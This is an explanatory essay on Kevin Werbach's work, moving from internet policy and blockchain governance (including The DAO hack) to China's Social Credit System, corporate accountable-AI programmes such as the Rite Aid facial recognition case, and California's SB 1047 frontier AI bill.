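# Kevin Werbach on AI governance and accountability

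## From internet policy to blockchain and China's Social Credit System

Kevin Werbach is a professor of legal studies and business ethics who studies how law and business should treat new digital technologies. From 1994 to 1998 he was Counsel for New Technology Policy at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that oversees American telephone and broadcast networks, and he helped develop the Clinton administration's policies on the internet and electronic commerce. He then edited the technology newsletter *Release 1.0*, and in 2004 he joined the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. According to his 2026 curriculum vitae, he has chaired Wharton's Department of Legal Studies and Business Ethics since 2021 and directed its Accountable AI Lab since 2025. He is also vice dean of the school's MBA programme for executives. Wharton's *Kevin Werbach* page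 credits him with four books. He wrote *The Blockchain and the New Architecture of Trust* (2018) and, with Dan Hunter, *For the Win* (2012), on using game design in business. He also edited the collections *After the Digital Tornado* (2020) and, with Bianca Kremer and Eva Micheler, *Foundations of Decentralized Organizations* (2026).

For most of his career, Werbach wrote about the internet and blockchain rather than AI. In that work he kept encountering the questions of what a government should do about a technical system that runs largely by its own rules, and who can step in when it goes wrong.

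### The internet as a feedback loop

In March 1997 the FCC published *Digital Tornado*, a staff working paper in which Werbach asked whether the agency's rules for telephones and broadcasting should apply to the internet. Werbach recalls in *After the Digital Tornado* that only about 15 percent of Americans used the internet at the time and 40 percent had a personal computer.

American communications law sorted companies by the service they provided, and the internet did not fit the categories. Werbach's example was the Communications Decency Act, which restricted indecent material online. Opponents of the act compared the internet to a telephone network, whose operators do not generally answer for what callers say, while supporters compared it to broadcasting, where a station can face fines for what it transmits. The choice of analogy largely determined the legal outcome. Werbach thought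 most such analogies failed because each older medium tied one service to one kind of wire or airwave, while the internet can carry voice, video and data over any of them. He proposed that governments start from the principles of avoiding unnecessary regulation and questioning whether traditional rules apply.

The principles rested on a model of the internet's growth that Werbach described as a feedback loop, a system whose output drives its own expansion. Once every kind of content is digital, services that used to run on separate networks compete with one another. Computing power at a given price doubles roughly every eighteen months (Moore's law), and a network's value rises with the square of the number of points connected to it (Metcalfe's law), so connections become both cheaper and more useful. Growth attracts money and talented people, and competition forces companies to use both.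 Extra capacity then makes room for heavier uses such as video, which create demand for still more capacity.

He drew three rules for government from the loop. Officials should plan for the network's growth instead of protecting its present shape. They should "swim with the current", using market pressures such as cost-based prices to reach public goals. And they should judge a policy by its combined effect on all the connected networks. For example, if the FCC let internet providers connect to the telephone network for free, internet use might rise, but telephone companies might raise their rates or cut quality to cover the cost.

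Werbach did not argue for leaving the internet entirely alone. He pointed out that federal research money had helped to create it, and that the FCC's decision to exempt internet providers from the charges that long-distance carriers paid was still shaping it. He listed dangers of too little government as well as too much. Companies acting in their own interest might exhaust shared resources. If the federal government did not mark out the areas that should stay free of regulation, states, localities and international bodies might each regulate them in their own way. He was optimistic that the internet would overcome obstacles to its growth, on the condition that effective self-correcting mechanisms existed.

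By 2020, Werbach's account of what followed was less cheerful. At the start of *The Siren Song*, his chapter in *After the Digital Tornado*, he writes that governments could have stamped out the digital platforms when they were weak but chose not to. The platforms grew into dominant companies that changed much of the world for the better and also did serious harm through pervasive data collection and automated decisions. He does not withdraw his 1997 advice in the chapter. But he had relied mainly on competition as a corrective, and by his own account it did not stop power from collecting in a few firms.

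Werbach compares AI to the early internet. In 2025 he told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication, that when he wrote the FCC paper, fewer than 50 million people worldwide were online, most of them dialling in to America Online, but the policy questions were already visible. AI in the years just after ChatGPT looked to him like a similar moment, with great promise and excitement but a poor understanding of what the effects would be. He also saw two differences. Machine learning is decades old, so in some respects AI is much further along than the dial-up internet was. And because the internet already exists, a company can put a new AI system in front of users around the world very quickly.

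The comparison leads him to a different emphasis than in 1997, when he treated uncertainty mostly as a reason for regulators to hold back. In the interview he calls the uncertain period the time when it matters most to dig into ethics, governance and regulation. The two views are compatible, since examining a problem early does not commit anyone to regulating it early, and *Digital Tornado* was itself an early examination. Still, a reader who knew only the 1997 paper would probably not have predicted his later position.

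### Blockchain, trust and The DAO

Werbach worked on blockchain between his work on the internet and his work on AI. A blockchain is a digital ledger that many computers keep, so that nobody has to trust a single party to maintain it. The first one, Bitcoin, began running in January 2009, after someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto circulated a short design for digital cash. Enthusiasts saw the technology as a way around banks, platforms and even governments. Werbach took it seriously in *The Blockchain and the New Architecture of Trust* but rejected the idea that it could do without law.

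The book distinguishes several kinds of trust. Peer-to-peer trust rests on personal ties and shared norms, as when someone lends money to a cousin, and it is hard to extend beyond a small group. Leviathan trust, which Werbach names after Thomas Hobbes's term for the sovereign state, lets strangers do business because courts and police enforce their agreements. Intermediary trust depends on a firm between the parties, such as the bank or online marketplace a buyer relies on when dealing with an unknown seller. Werbach describes what a blockchain adds as "trustless trust", a phrase he borrows from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Users trust the ledger as a whole without trusting any particular person or company that keeps it.

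Bitcoin achieves this through a contest. About every ten minutes, the owners of computers on the network, known as miners, compete to add the next block of transactions and earn new bitcoin. The winner is in effect random, but more computing power improves the odds, so miners spend tens of millions of dollars a day on hardware and electricity. To rewrite the record, a thief would need more computing power than the rest of the network combined. Miners therefore protect the ledger by pursuing their own profit, and a transaction becomes harder to alter the longer it has been there.

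Trust, as Werbach uses the word, always involves some vulnerability, because people commit themselves while some risk remains. Believing that two and two make four carries no such risk, so it isn't trust. People benefit from trusting because they can skip much of the checking and self-protection they would otherwise need. Good cryptography cannot remove the need for trust altogether, since users of a blockchain still depend on the people who write its software and on whoever decides what happens when the software fails.

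The dependence grows with smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and carry out their terms automatically. People trust an ordinary contract because the state will enforce it. The ledger provides similar confidence in a smart contract, so Werbach regards blockchain as a technology of governance, comparable in function to law. He also considers it immature, with little capacity to correct errors or handle situations its programmers did not foresee. Legal systems have courts and legislatures for those purposes.

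*The Siren Song* develops the point through immutability, which means that nobody can easily change a transaction once the network has accepted it. Nakamoto wanted this because reversible payments require someone to settle disputes, and users would have to trust that person. Werbach compares immutability to the ropes in the *Odyssey*. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens but knows that he will steer towards them if he does, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to untie him. Economists call this a commitment device. A runner makes one when she promises a friend $1,000 if she slows to a walk, because she expects to be tempted and wants to make giving in expensive. People who put transactions on a blockchain likewise give up the option of reversing them, which allows others to rely on the ledger. This becomes a problem in an emergency, when a transaction needs to be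 reversed and the commitment still holds.

That happened in June 2016 to The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization"), an investment fund that existed as a set of smart contracts on Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for such programs. People bought tokens with Ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects the fund should finance. Those who invested more got more votes and a larger share of any income. The sale raised 11.5 million Ether, worth about $150 million at the time and nearly 15 percent of all the Ether in circulation.

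Before the fund had financed anything, someone found a flaw in the code that governed withdrawals. A participant could repeat a payment request before the contract had registered the first payout, and the contract would keep paying. The attacker used this flaw to move roughly a third of the pool, about $50 million, into a separate "child DAO". The code permitted every step, but it also had a rule that kept withdrawn money inside the system for thirty days, and that rule saved the investors.

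During those thirty days the Ethereum Foundation, the organisation behind the network, produced a software upgrade that split the blockchain, an operation called a fork. The new version of the ledger returned the money to its owners. Most of the community adopted it, but a minority kept using the old version, on which the attacker still held the funds. That chain survives as Ethereum Classic.

Werbach takes the dissenters' objections seriously. They asked why anyone should rely on a permanent record if the foundation could persuade most of the network to rewrite it. The next case might be less clearly a theft, or the rewrite might favour the foundation's own leaders. Werbach draws a comparison with banks, which took larger risks before the 2008 crisis when they expected governments to rescue them. Many of the people connected with The DAO also had ties to the Ethereum Foundation, which made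 the rescue look worse. Still, he does not conclude that the theft should have been left in place. He thinks a good commitment should be strong enough to produce the behaviour people want from it, but should still let them override it through a proper procedure when they absolutely must. Ethereum was able to override the record in 2016, but it had to improvise the procedure for doing so.

The DAO was in some ways an easy case because the sum was large, the theft was fairly obvious and there was a month in which to act. Werbach also discusses a failure that was harder to resolve. In November 2017, a user discovered a bug in wallet software from the company Parity and deleted the faulty smart contract, allegedly to prevent a theft. The deletion cut everyone off from more than $280 million of Ether, although the ledger still recorded it correctly.

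The problem with this remedy is that if a network has a working process for overriding its own records, its users must again trust whoever controls that process, and an ordinary database run by a reputable company might serve them just as well. Werbach's account of trust partly answers this objection. If trust is always a matter of degree, a ledger that is very hard to change can be worth having even though changing it is not impossible. How much of its advantage blockchain keeps depends on who can override the records and how often they do it.

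The chapter extends the argument from cryptocurrency to rule by algorithm in general. Internet law had mostly dealt with systems that were too fluid, in which software evaded legal categories and data crossed borders. Immutable code creates the opposite problem, because everyone may agree that an action was wrongful and still no one may have the power to undo it. Werbach also finds it ironic that blockchain's supporters speak of freedom, when people trust a blockchain because it takes away its users' freedom to depart from the agreed record. He expected blockchain to need better governance before it could succeed at scale, by which he meant human institutions able to correct the code.

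### The Social Credit System as algorithmic regulation

A blockchain in its pure form is rule by algorithm without a state, whereas in China's Social Credit System the state does the ruling. Werbach first posted *Orwell That Ends Well*, his study of the Chinese system, in May 2020, and the *University of Illinois Law Review* published the final version in 2022. He begins by noting that scholars, officials and executives in Europe and the United States, who disagree about nearly everything else in digital policy, all cite the system as an example to avoid.

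Many of them have had the wrong system in mind. In the popular picture, every Chinese citizen has a single score that rises and falls with their conduct. *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (2022), a study from the German China research institute MERICS, reports that the original plan contained no such score and that the government was not going to introduce one. CHRGJ (2021), a human rights centre at New York University, describes scattered experiments by ministries, city governments and public transport networks, with differing aims. The Chinese word translated as "credit", *xinyong*, covers financial creditworthiness, compliance with regulations and moral trustworthiness.

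The schemes all use shared information and lists. As the British innovation foundation Nesta explains, an agency puts people or companies on a blacklist when they have broken a law, a regulation or a binding decision, and puts those with exemplary records on a "redlist". Public platforms collect the names. Other agencies then add their own consequences under a national programme of joint rewards and sanctions, so an offence in one field can lead to penalties in others. For instance, a person who ignores a court judgment may be unable to buy an air ticket.

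Werbach calls the Western view of China's Social Credit System "if not wholly incorrect, decidedly incomplete". He sees the system as the world's most advanced prototype of algorithmic regulation, the use of data collection and automated analysis to steer or enforce behaviour. In the published version, *Orwell that Ends Well?*, he identifies three components. The first is data as infrastructure, meaning that the state treats compliance records as a common resource for many regulators. The second is feedback mechanisms, which turn the data into rewards and penalties that push people and firms towards the outcomes the government wants. The third is a regime of oversight, consisting of guiding principles and legal restraints, which he considers an integral part of the system.

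Werbach's case for a revised view rests mainly on the third component, oversight. In *Rule of Trust*, Chen, Lin and Liu also set out to correct myths in the international press, and they divide the system into information gathering, information sharing, labelling and joint sanctions. These four mechanisms correspond fairly well to Werbach's data and feedback components, but none corresponds to oversight. He saw the system as an effort both to expand algorithmic control and to restrain its abuses, while others saw it as a machine for control. He grants that the system is imperfect and says some of the imperfections are deliberate.

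Werbach thinks the Chinese system may be a preview of other countries' future or a cautionary tale that leads them to choose another path. In either case, he thinks they should study its merits as well as its flaws, because they face the same underlying problems of platform power, relentless data collection and algorithmic decisions. The main merit he sees is that China's planners treated restraint as something to build into the system. In *The Chinese Social Credit System*, Mac Síthigh and Siems give some support to comparing China with other countries. They treat the Chinese schemes as one instance of a wider practice of rating people, which includes consumer credit scores and the ratings on eBay, Uber and Airbnb.

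Cheung and Chen take a much darker view of the same system in *From Datafication to Data State*, an article from the same year as Werbach's final version. They use the system to define a "data state", in which a government can comprehensively monitor, evaluate and control its subjects through data and leaves them little room to defend their autonomy. One of the inherent defects they identify is that the system judges individuals on information it has stripped of context. The two readings differ on whether the legal restraints protect anybody. Rules from Beijing can stop a city bureau from inventing its own punishments without limiting the party leadership that issued them. Werbach's third component could therefore be real and still offer citizens far less protection than the same words would imply in a country with independent courts.

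Evidence on companies leans towards the critics. In *China's Corporate Social Credit System and the Dawn of Surveillance State Capitalism*, Lin and Milhaupt analysed corporate scores from Zhejiang, at the time the only province that published them. The scores are supposed to measure whether firms obey the law, but politically connected firms scored higher. The difference came from a "social responsibility" category that favours government awards and gifts to officially approved causes. The finding covers only one province, and firms rather than individuals, but it shows how a system for checking legal compliance can reward loyalty even when everyone follows its rules.

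The system has since become more legalistic and less like the popular picture. MERICS found that by May 2022, some cities that had run pilot schemes using points to encourage conduct beyond what the law requires had ended them or made them voluntary. Work on a national Social Credit Law was under way. A 2022 national list sets out the disciplinary measures that authorities may use, and von Blomberg and Yu examine it in a study of social credit as regulation by reputation. These changes fit Werbach's claim that restraint is part of the project.

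Werbach's description of the Social Credit System as advanced has held up less well. Agencies still had difficulty sharing data, and MERICS judged social credit to be among the least digitised of China's monitoring schemes. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, likewise finds that the party's technological vision often clashed with how officials carried it out. Von Blomberg and Yu point out that the negative entries are violations of law, which the authorities relabel as evidence of untrustworthiness and publish. Much of the system has consisted of officials keeping and circulating lists, with little use of algorithms.

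## Accountability inside companies that build or use AI

Werbach wants companies that make or use AI to build in restraint, as he thought China's planners had. For companies, much of that restraint has to come from their own managers. He calls the result accountable AI.

### What Werbach means by accountability

The definition appears in *What is Accountable AI?*, an essay in Werbach's online newsletter. It grew out of an exercise at the start of a compulsory MBA course on responsibility in business, in which he asks students what "responsibility" means and discusses their answers. They always arrive at accountability, which he breaks into three parts. Accountable people have obligations to others, it is possible to evaluate whether they have met them, and failure may have consequences.

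Werbach's examples of accountability include the voice in a person's head, guidance from a friend or supervisor, an organisation's rules and government sanctions, so the consequences need not be legal. Without any of these, he argues, responsibility may become a set of principles that nobody enforces, as when a company publishes a statement on fairness and nothing happens to managers who ignore it. It may also become mere compliance, which he considers too rigid for the situations companies face.

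Werbach prefers "accountability" to the other common terms. In an interview for The Inquirer's *AI tools come with risks. This Wharton professor is teaching ‘accountable AI.’* (2024), he warned that the term "AI ethics" leads people to dwell on principles instead of practical steps. He thought "responsible AI" was closer, but that it still does not get organisations to work out who must answer for what. The European Union chose "trustworthy AI", and Werbach treats trustworthiness as one of the values that accountability should put into practice. He also likes the word "accountability" because, as he pointed out in The Philadelphia Citizen's *Is There Such A Thing As Accountable AI?*, it has "counting" in it, which nudges people towards measurement and management.

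### The Rite Aid case

Werbach's essay briefly mentions Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, to show that existing law already applies to AI even though the United States has no general AI statute. The case fits his definition well enough to examine in more detail.

Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition against shoplifters. Software compared shoppers' faces with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people the company suspected of wrongdoing. When it found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones, in most cases with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, took the company to court in December 2023.

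The first part of the definition concerns who owed what to whom. The FTC Act prohibits unfair practices, and the FTC (2023) argued in its complaint that Rite Aid therefore had to take reasonable measures to keep the technology from harming shoppers. The company also owed the agency a documented data security programme under a 2010 settlement. Rite Aid's suppliers had promised very little, and one contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentifying people, so the duty stayed with Rite Aid as the deployer, the company that used the system.

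According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid did not test the software before installing it, or even ask its suppliers for test results. The FTC later found that in about seven months the system produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the one that had put the matched person on the list. A single entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, across more than 130 stores. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. Employees called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a photograph of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

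Rite Aid's policies set standards for watchlist photographs, called for an hour or two of staff training and required employees to record the outcome of every alert. But the company regularly broke the photo standards, hardly ever checked that the training had happened, and did not record an outcome for about two thirds of alerts. This is close to what Werbach means by principles with no weight. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

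Under the settlement the FTC announced, Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It must delete the images and any algorithms it developed from them, and its chief executive must certify compliance every year. Werbach accurately summarizes the terms as a five-year ban and the destruction of data. But no court had tested the allegations, and VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* quotes the company's statement that it fundamentally disagreed with the facial recognition claims, which concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores that it had ended more than three years earlier.

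When the ban came, Rite Aid had already stopped using the technology and was in bankruptcy proceedings. The announced terms included no fine and no compensation for the shoppers. The regulator could evaluate the system in detail afterward, but it did little for the people whom employees had wrongly accused in the meantime. Only Rite Aid could have caught the errors as they happened, which is probably the best argument for Werbach's interest in what firms do internally.

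### Five reasons to act early

Werbach gives companies five reasons to build such programmes before regulators require them. The first is ethical. He thinks firms should want to avoid abusing personal data or reinforcing bias against disadvantaged groups, and should not wait for supporting figures. He relied on surveys from 2022 and 2023 for the other four reasons: risk, trust, business benefit and regulation.

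Werbach cited a count by the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, in which 18 percent of S&P 500 companies named AI as a risk factor in their 2023 annual reports. He said on his podcast that the share should probably have been higher. In a 2022 survey by DataRobot, which sells AI software, more than a third of respondents said their firms had already had an incident of AI bias. Of those, 62 percent reported losing revenue because of it, which is at least a fifth of all respondents. By May 2024, Wharton Executive Education's *Accountable AI* (2024) was citing a newer Weil survey in which more than 40 percent of S&P 500 companies made some disclosure about AI. That category is broader than "risk factor", so the two Weil figures are not directly comparable.

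Werbach's argument from trust, a theme he carried over from his blockchain book, starts from the idea that people who distrust AI will resist using it. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 52 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Wharton Executive Education's *The Business Case for Proactive AI Governance* (2025) reports that consumers' satisfaction with generative AI fell from 41 to 37 percent in a year. It also cites a Gallup finding that almost two thirds of consumers do not realise that products they use contain AI. The Gallup finding weakens the commercial argument, because people cannot deliberately avoid a technology they haven't noticed.

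Werbach says businesses benefit from dealing with ethical problems early because they can then put AI to use sooner. He pointed to a 2023 survey of marketing leaders by the company Algomarketing, in which three quarters said their firms had delayed projects over ethical concerns. This figure supports the claim that such concerns slow companies down, but it does not show whether a governance programme speeds them up again.

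The evidence on regulation came from a 2023 survey by KPMG, an accounting firm with a commercial interest in audits. Of the respondents, 84 percent expected the law to require independent audits of AI models within four years, but only 18 percent thought their own firms had the expertise to carry them out. Werbach was just as confident that regulation was coming, and in 2024 he spoke of a regulatory "tidal wave". Regulation has arrived more slowly than that phrase suggests. According to the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, European lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone several major deadlines in their AI law. But part of Werbach's argument never depended on new laws. Health privacy law already limits what a hospital can do with patient data, and American regulators had already penalised a tutoring company whose hiring algorithm screened out older applicants.

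He also tells companies a joke about two campers who hear a bear. One puts on running shoes and explains that he only has to outrun the other. His point is that regulators will go after the bottom quarter of firms, so a company should have a programme to show them, even an imperfect one. This is shrewd advice for a company's lawyer but less reassuring for the public, because a firm can do better than its worst competitors and still do a good deal of harm.

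### From principles to a playbook

Practical advice takes up more of Werbach's later work. He is the only contributor to Wharton Executive Education's *Operationalize AI Accountability*, a short guide for business leaders from September 2025, which has six steps:

1. Decide what each AI system is for and what it must never do. A company might, for instance, rule out facial recognition in sensitive settings.
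2. Set up a governance board that includes people from the legal, risk, ethics and operations departments as well as data scientists, and have it review the uses with the greatest impact.
3. Make a named person or team responsible for the system's behaviour, with the authority to act and a clear route for raising concerns.
4. Use models whose decisions the company can explain to people who are not experts.
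5. Test regularly for bias and harm, including in simulated unusual cases.
6. Record how the company trained, tested, deployed and updated the system, and keep evaluating it after launch.

By the FTC's account, Rite Aid would have failed the testing and record-keeping steps. The fourth step is the hardest to take literally. According to the guide, nobody can trust a decision that nobody can explain, yet in early 2025 Werbach described explaining generative AI as an area of advanced research. A company that applied the rule strictly could use chatbots for very few important decisions.

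The guide uses Mastercard as an example. The payments company has an AI Governance Council, where several departments review its AI projects together, and a set of principles covering privacy, transparency, accountability, fairness and inclusion. It also works with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, on testing for bias. Caroline Louveaux, who leads this work at Mastercard, discussed on Werbach's podcast, *The Road to Accountable AI*, how the firm automates assessments of low-risk uses while executives keep oversight through the council.

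The six steps are sensible advice, but nobody has really tested them yet. The guide describes what Mastercard has set up but gives no evidence that it has prevented harm. Werbach knows that such evidence is scarce. He told Knowledge at Wharton in 2025 that even the most advanced companies were asking which governance mechanisms work, and that his new Lab would study what organisations do before recommending best practices. He chaired a panel on the subject at the Lab's conference in February 2026, and the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative headed its report "Still Early Days".

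Werbach develops these ideas mainly through teaching and through the Lab. He has taught an MBA course on the subject since 2016, long before most companies had anyone working on it. He recalls in *Expert Voices on the Road to Accountable AI* that in those years he could easily find examples of AI gone wrong but struggled to find examples of AI done right. In 2024 he added an eight-week online course for executives. It covers accuracy and transparency, the privacy and copyright problems of acquiring data, discrimination, manipulation and misinformation, and the effects of AI on work. The Lab opened in January 2025 and studies regulation, ethics and governance inside organisations. Werbach now leads it with Rory Van Loo, a scholar of consumer regulation.

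### Half measures and weak incentives

Some legal scholars doubt that internal programmes can do much without firm legal limits. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues do not discuss Werbach, but they criticise the kind of tools he recommends. They argue that ethics codes and advisory boards are little more than lip service when they have no power to change a product's design or the conduct of the people who deploy it. Audits and assessments have a poor record too. Companies have used similar procedures to turn privacy law into box-ticking while they went on collecting data. Such measures may even do harm by making lawmakers think they have done enough. Hartzog and colleagues accept these measures as parts of a larger scheme, but also want legal duties of loyalty and care, a right for injured people to sue, and outright bans on the most dangerous systems.

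Werbach concedes that a company "can easily describe itself as accountable with no real commitment," and adds that many have. He also says that AI needs its own legislation, although he expects it to be only one piece of the solution. He defends the word "accountability" because it at least directs attention to constraints and assessments that a company can act on.

Disagreement remains over whether some systems should exist at all. Better testing would have spared many Rite Aid customers a false accusation, but a perfectly accurate system would still have scanned the face of everyone who came in for a prescription. Werbach's first step lets a company rule out such a use, but the company can reverse that decision the following year. The announcement of a webinar he led, Wharton's *Accountable AI*, presents the approach as a way to accelerate effective use of AI, not to slow its development.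 His definition also takes a broad view of what counts as a consequence. If a guilty conscience counts, a firm can be accountable in his sense without answering to anyone outside it, which Hartzog and colleagues would be unlikely to accept.

Ravit Dotan, an AI ethics consultant and researcher, said on the podcast that in her experience companies often know what they ought to do but hand AI ethics to separate teams with little power or money. Their incentives also discourage engineers from raising concerns. Governance frameworks list the structures a company should have but do not help anyone work around these obstacles. Another guest, Trey Causey, who used to head responsible AI at the job site Indeed, said such teams get little credit for their successes because people see their failures but not the harms they prevent.

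Werbach himself puts more weight on ignorance. Executives tell him they do not know what other firms are doing or what good practice looks like. Both accounts can be true of different companies, but Dotan's better fits a survey by the consulting firm BCG, which Wharton (2024) cited when it launched Werbach's executive course. The survey found that 84 percent of executives thought responsible AI belonged on top management's agenda, but only 25 percent had comprehensive programmes. More information about best practice will not close that gap if people harm their careers by raising problems.

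The playbook partly meets Dotan's objection. It recommends giving the responsible team the operational authority she finds missing, but has no advice for a team whose executives refuse. Another of its examples, the software company Salesforce, has made responsible AI part of its company-wide goal-setting. This is closer to what Dotan recommends than a separate review board is, because it can affect what managers expect of the engineers who build the products.

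## California's SB 1047 and the case for regulating frontier developers

Werbach's advice to companies covers any organisation that uses AI, from a pharmacy chain to a payments firm. In August 2024 he turned to SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed legal duties on the few companies that build the most capable models. He wrote two newsletter essays about it, *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real* (2024) and a *Part II* (2024). Critics had persuaded him that the bill was unnecessary, vague and a threat to American AI development, but he came to support it after reading the text and following its amendments.

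### AI safety and AI governance

Werbach divides AI regulation into two categories. AI safety deals with potentially catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI, while AI governance deals with how everyone who builds or uses AI maps, measures and manages its risks. A drugstore that uses facial recognition, as Rite Aid did, does not need to worry that someone will use the software to create a bioweapon, but it should take reasonable steps against discriminatory bias and face consequences if it does not. Those steps do not address the mass harm a frontier model might make possible, so Werbach wants both kinds of rules.

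Werbach believed that public debate had concentrated on safety while lawmakers mostly wrote governance rules. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI both required limited disclosures about the most powerful models, but they mostly addressed more ordinary risks. He described SB 1047 as the world's first major AI safety legislation.

The distinction depends on both the size of the harm and who has to prevent it, and these do not always go together. A water company that let a frontier model control its pumps would be an ordinary deployer, but a failure could be catastrophic. Several objections to SB 1047 concern such cases.

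### What the amended bill required

State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Opponents included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

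The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company also counted as a developer under the bill if it fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million.

Suppose three invented firms each pay $80 million for every 10^26 operations:

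- Aspen trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $160 million. The bill covers it.
- Birch, a start-up, trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations for $64 million. It falls below both thresholds and has no duties, whatever its model can do.
- Cedar downloads Aspen's open-weight model and fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25 operations for $32 million. The bill covers Cedar too. If Cedar had spent only $12 million, it would have passed the cost threshold but not the computing threshold, and the bill would not have applied.

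Werbach mentions only the $10 million threshold for modified models, so he slightly overstates the bill's reach. He also lists the potential to cause $500 million in harm as a condition of coverage, but in the bill that figure is part of the definition of "critical harm". Aspen would therefore have had duties even if it thought its model harmless. Critical harm includes mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also includes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acts with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. Harms of similar gravity count as well.

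Before training, Aspen would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. Aspen would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. A violation that caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $16 million for Aspen. A repeat violation could have brought a penalty of up to 30 percent, or $48 million.

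### The amendments that changed his mind

Werbach lists early objections to the bill and the changes he thinks dealt with them. Nathan Calvin explains many of the same changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill. Most, but not all, of Werbach's list matches the final text.

| Early provision | Change Werbach cited | Final text |
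|---|---|---|
| Developers must give "reasonable assurance" of safety | They must take "reasonable care" | Same |
| The threshold ignores falling training costs | Training must also cost $100 million | Same, with yearly adjustment for inflation |
| Developers must be able to shut down every copy | The duty covers only copies they control | Same |
| Users of open-weight models might inherit duties | Only those who spend $10 million on fine-tuning have duties, and a "limited duty exemption" may apply | A computing threshold applies as well, and there is no exemption by that name |
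| A new Frontier Model Division oversees developers | Gone | An existing agency takes over its main tasks, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
| False safety filings risk perjury charges | Gone | Gone |
| Cloud companies must make disclosures | Gone | Cloud companies must still identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model |
| The state can punish an inadequate plan when no harm has occurred | Gone | Penalties still apply to imminent threats, and the attorney general can seek court orders |

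Werbach overstated three of the changes by calling the provisions "gone". He was still right that the amendments were substantive, since they removed the perjury threat and made the shutdown rule workable for open-weight models. He thought "reasonable assurance" and its replacement, "reasonable care", meant the same thing in practice, but he welcomed the change because a court might have read "assurance" more strictly.

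### The objections and his replies

One of the objections Werbach found most compelling came from the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that a model usually lacks the information that makes a request recognizably dangerous. A phishing email, for example, reads like any other email. The harm lies in the web page it links to, which is not available to the model writing the email, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

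Werbach agrees that safety work on models has limits, but he does not think those limits excuse developers from doing it. Safeguards that an expert can remove may still stop other people, and research at the leading labs improves practice elsewhere. He also thinks a government can supervise a few rich developers much more easily than countless deployed systems. The European Union's detailed rules for deployed systems worried him more than SB 1047 did.

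Narayanan and Kapoor concede that testing and aligning models is not useless, and that their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to deliberate misuse. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it. Werbach's answer is weaker on what the bill would have required developers to find out. If, as Narayanan and Kapoor maintain, someone can always misuse a model, then a developer that tests for misuse will always find some. The law would have to specify how much is acceptable, and SB 1047 relied on the phrase "reasonable care" to do so.

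Critics called language such as "reasonable care" vague. Werbach admits that AI safety has no bright lines, and argues that a flexible standard suits it for that reason. Reasonable care comes from negligence law and means the precautions a normal actor in the same position would take, so a developer would not have had to guarantee safety. He was uneasy about a duty to follow "all covered guidance", but the final text only required developers to consider best practices and official guidance.

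This is a good answer to the charge that the bill demanded the impossible, but it is less helpful to a developer that wants to know in advance whether it is complying. A court deciding whether a surgeon took reasonable care can draw on long experience of surgery, and nothing comparable existed for frontier models. The bill listed factors for courts to weigh, including how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of its peers, but made none of them conclusive.

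Opponents also predicted that the bill would kill start-ups and slow research. Werbach points to the bill's thresholds, which many critics had ignored. A start-up like Birch would have had no duties, although it might have suffered if a larger developer stopped publishing a model it relied on. He thought the big labs were spending too much in a race they considered existential to give it up over a safety law. He compares them with social media companies, which kept business models that invade privacy despite heavy sanctions in Europe. The comparison supports his claim that regulation would not drive the labs away, but it also suggests that regulation may fail to change what large companies do, which is awkward for a supporter of the bill.

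Werbach took the effect on open-weight models more seriously, because he wants such models to exist. He accepts the argument made by Meta, then the best-known American company publishing them, that open models spread innovation and improve safety by bringing in more developers. They also keep power from concentrating in a few labs. He wanted to limit their risks but thought banning them would not keep them from people with bad intentions. As he read the bill, Meta would have had to follow safety practices for its own model but would not have been responsible for versions that other people ran.

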